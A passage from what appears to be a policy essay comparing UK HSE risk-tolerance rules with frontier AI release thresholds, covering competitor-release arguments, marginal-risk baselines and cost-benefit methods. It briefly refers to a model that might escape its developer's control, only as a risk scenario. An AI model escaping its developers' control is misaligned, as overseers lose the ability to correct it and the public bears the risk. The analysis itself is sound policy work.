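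HSE has also been cautious about using such criteria. In guidance it has since withdrawn, it said that inspectors would not enforce improvements where the only concern was the risk of many deaths at once, and that researchers had questioned formulas that give extra weight to large accidents. In a briefing for its technical advisers, HSE listed problems it needed to resolve before it could build such risks explicitly into its rules for chemical sites and land use.

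Having a limit is easier to defend than setting it at 1 in 100 million. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Anyone who agrees will want some limit on the chance of a million deaths, but the 1 in 100 million figure follows only if the slope is right and the comparison with a chemical site is valid.

### If a rival would release a similar model anyway

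If a competitor is about to release a similar model, withholding would prevent less danger but also sacrifice less benefit, since users could turn to the competitor. A developer may argue that withholding then achieves nothing, but the thresholds depend on whether the danger prevented or the benefit sacrificed falls further.

| What the rival's model would do | Benefit lost by withholding | Share of the risk removed | Even-handed threshold | ALARP threshold |
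|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | £20 billion | All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Replace 90% of the benefit and 90% of the risk | £2 billion | A tenth | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Replace half the benefit and 90% of the risk | £10 billion | A tenth | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Replace 90% of the benefit and add a separate risk of its own | £2 billion | All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the second row the thresholds don't move, because withholding prevents little harm but also deprives users of little. The third row fits misuse fairly well. A terrorist needs only one capable model, so a second one may add little danger while still giving customers better service. The last row fits a model that might escape its developer's control. A second such model adds another chance of disaster and gives users little that is new. The argument from rivals is therefore much stronger for misuse than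 for loss of control. The argument would be stronger still if the rival were more careless, because withholding could then push users towards a more dangerous model.

The law on each side would help the developer less than the table does. Under a medicine-style gate, the rival would need permission too, and a model it might release later would not count as a comparator. If the rival's model is already on sale, most of the £20 billion disappears.

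Under ALARP, HSE counts only risks that the duty-holder can control. In its example, a railway that raises its fares does not have to consider that some passengers may switch to cars, which are more dangerous, though the government properly could. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a release by pointing to what its customers would otherwise use. HSE's limit for multiple deaths also applies to each activity on its own, whatever competitors do.

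AI companies give rivals much more weight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how many companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline. Some compare the model with a competitor's, and others with their own previous model, with human performance or with the world at an earlier date. The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Under that rule, once one dangerous model is public, another that enables the same threat becomes acceptable.

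Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if each company measures risk against a baseline that keeps moving. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe overall. That works when the existing system is already safe enough, which nobody has established for frontier models. If ten developers each release a model because they expect the other nine to, all ten are right about the others, and the public faces a risk that no one judged worth taking. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that governments have let talk of an arms race replace a decision about how much risk the public should accept, and that safety thresholds have fallen as a result.

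### What research on AI thresholds says about benefits

Both calculations require an estimate of p, which most developers don't produce. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers usually set capability thresholds, which require more safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. A developer may learn from a capability threshold that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but not how many people would try, how many would succeed or how many deaths would result.

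*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually state a risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, and reports that none had explicitly done so. It follows the example of American aviation, where the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the tolerable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. For a single aircraft in constant flight, that is less than one failure in about 114,000 years. Even the ALARP threshold in the invented case, one disaster killing a million people every 1,000 years, looks very permissive by comparison.

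Researchers have not settled how benefits should count in the decision. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They conclude that developers should consider benefits alongside risks, and that large benefits may justify some increase in risk. But they think nobody can yet measure the benefits well enough for a proper comparison. Estimates of some risks also have unacceptably large error bars, so for those risks they recommend describing scenarios instead of calculating. They would keep a model off the market if safeguards could not reduce its risk to an acceptable level. Their position is closer to HSE's framework, which sets an upper limit on risk and allows trade-offs below it, than to an even-handed balance of risks and benefits.

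Ziosi and colleagues are more skeptical of cost-benefit analysis, the method used here. They consider it poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, and note that it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. A few companies do refer to benefits. Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic weighed both when setting the deployment standards in its 2025 policy. But the best method for such decisions is still an open problem.

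One candidate is robust decision making, a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures instead of one average. In the invented case, full release would gain almost £20 billion a year if p were 1 in 100,000 and lose £180 billion if it were 1 in 10. Suppose releasing the model only to vetted customers would bring benefits of £8 billion and a tenth of the risk. This would gain almost £8 billion at the lower value of p and lose £12 billion at the higher. A cautious planner might prefer this option to both full release and no release, but neither threshold would identify it.

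Other proposals focus on the dangers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for errors in estimating risks and judging safeguards. This margin has much the same effect as a disproportion factor. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts in 2024, begins by noting that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

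### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

Multiplying a very small probability by an enormous loss can give almost any answer. If the disaster killed all 8 billion people instead of one million, the even-handed threshold would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 800,000. If the regulator also counted future generations and made the loss a thousand times greater, it would fall to 1 in 800 million. No test can show whether a model's risk is below a threshold that low.

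The probability estimate may also be wrong, and the chance of error can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the original estimate, and it depends almost entirely on how far one trusts the analysts.

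This objection is strongest against the extended HSE limit, since nobody could show that a model's risk is below 1 in 100 million. It is much weaker against thresholds of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, which are not tiny probabilities. A developer that cannot rule out a 1 in 100 chance of a million deaths has a problem that does not come from multiplying the probability by the number of deaths.

Expected losses can also make a disaster look more acceptable than it is. The physicist Adrian Kent argued this in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines attempts to show that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. People are generally averse to risk, so a disaster that kills N people is at least N times as bad as one death. Kent concluded that a risk of global catastrophe is acceptable only if killing the expected number of people for certain would also be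 acceptable, and perhaps not even then. By that standard, a regulator that allows the model at a risk of 1 in 100 must be willing to accept 10,000 certain deaths a year in return for the model's £20 billion, or 1,000 a year at the ALARP threshold.
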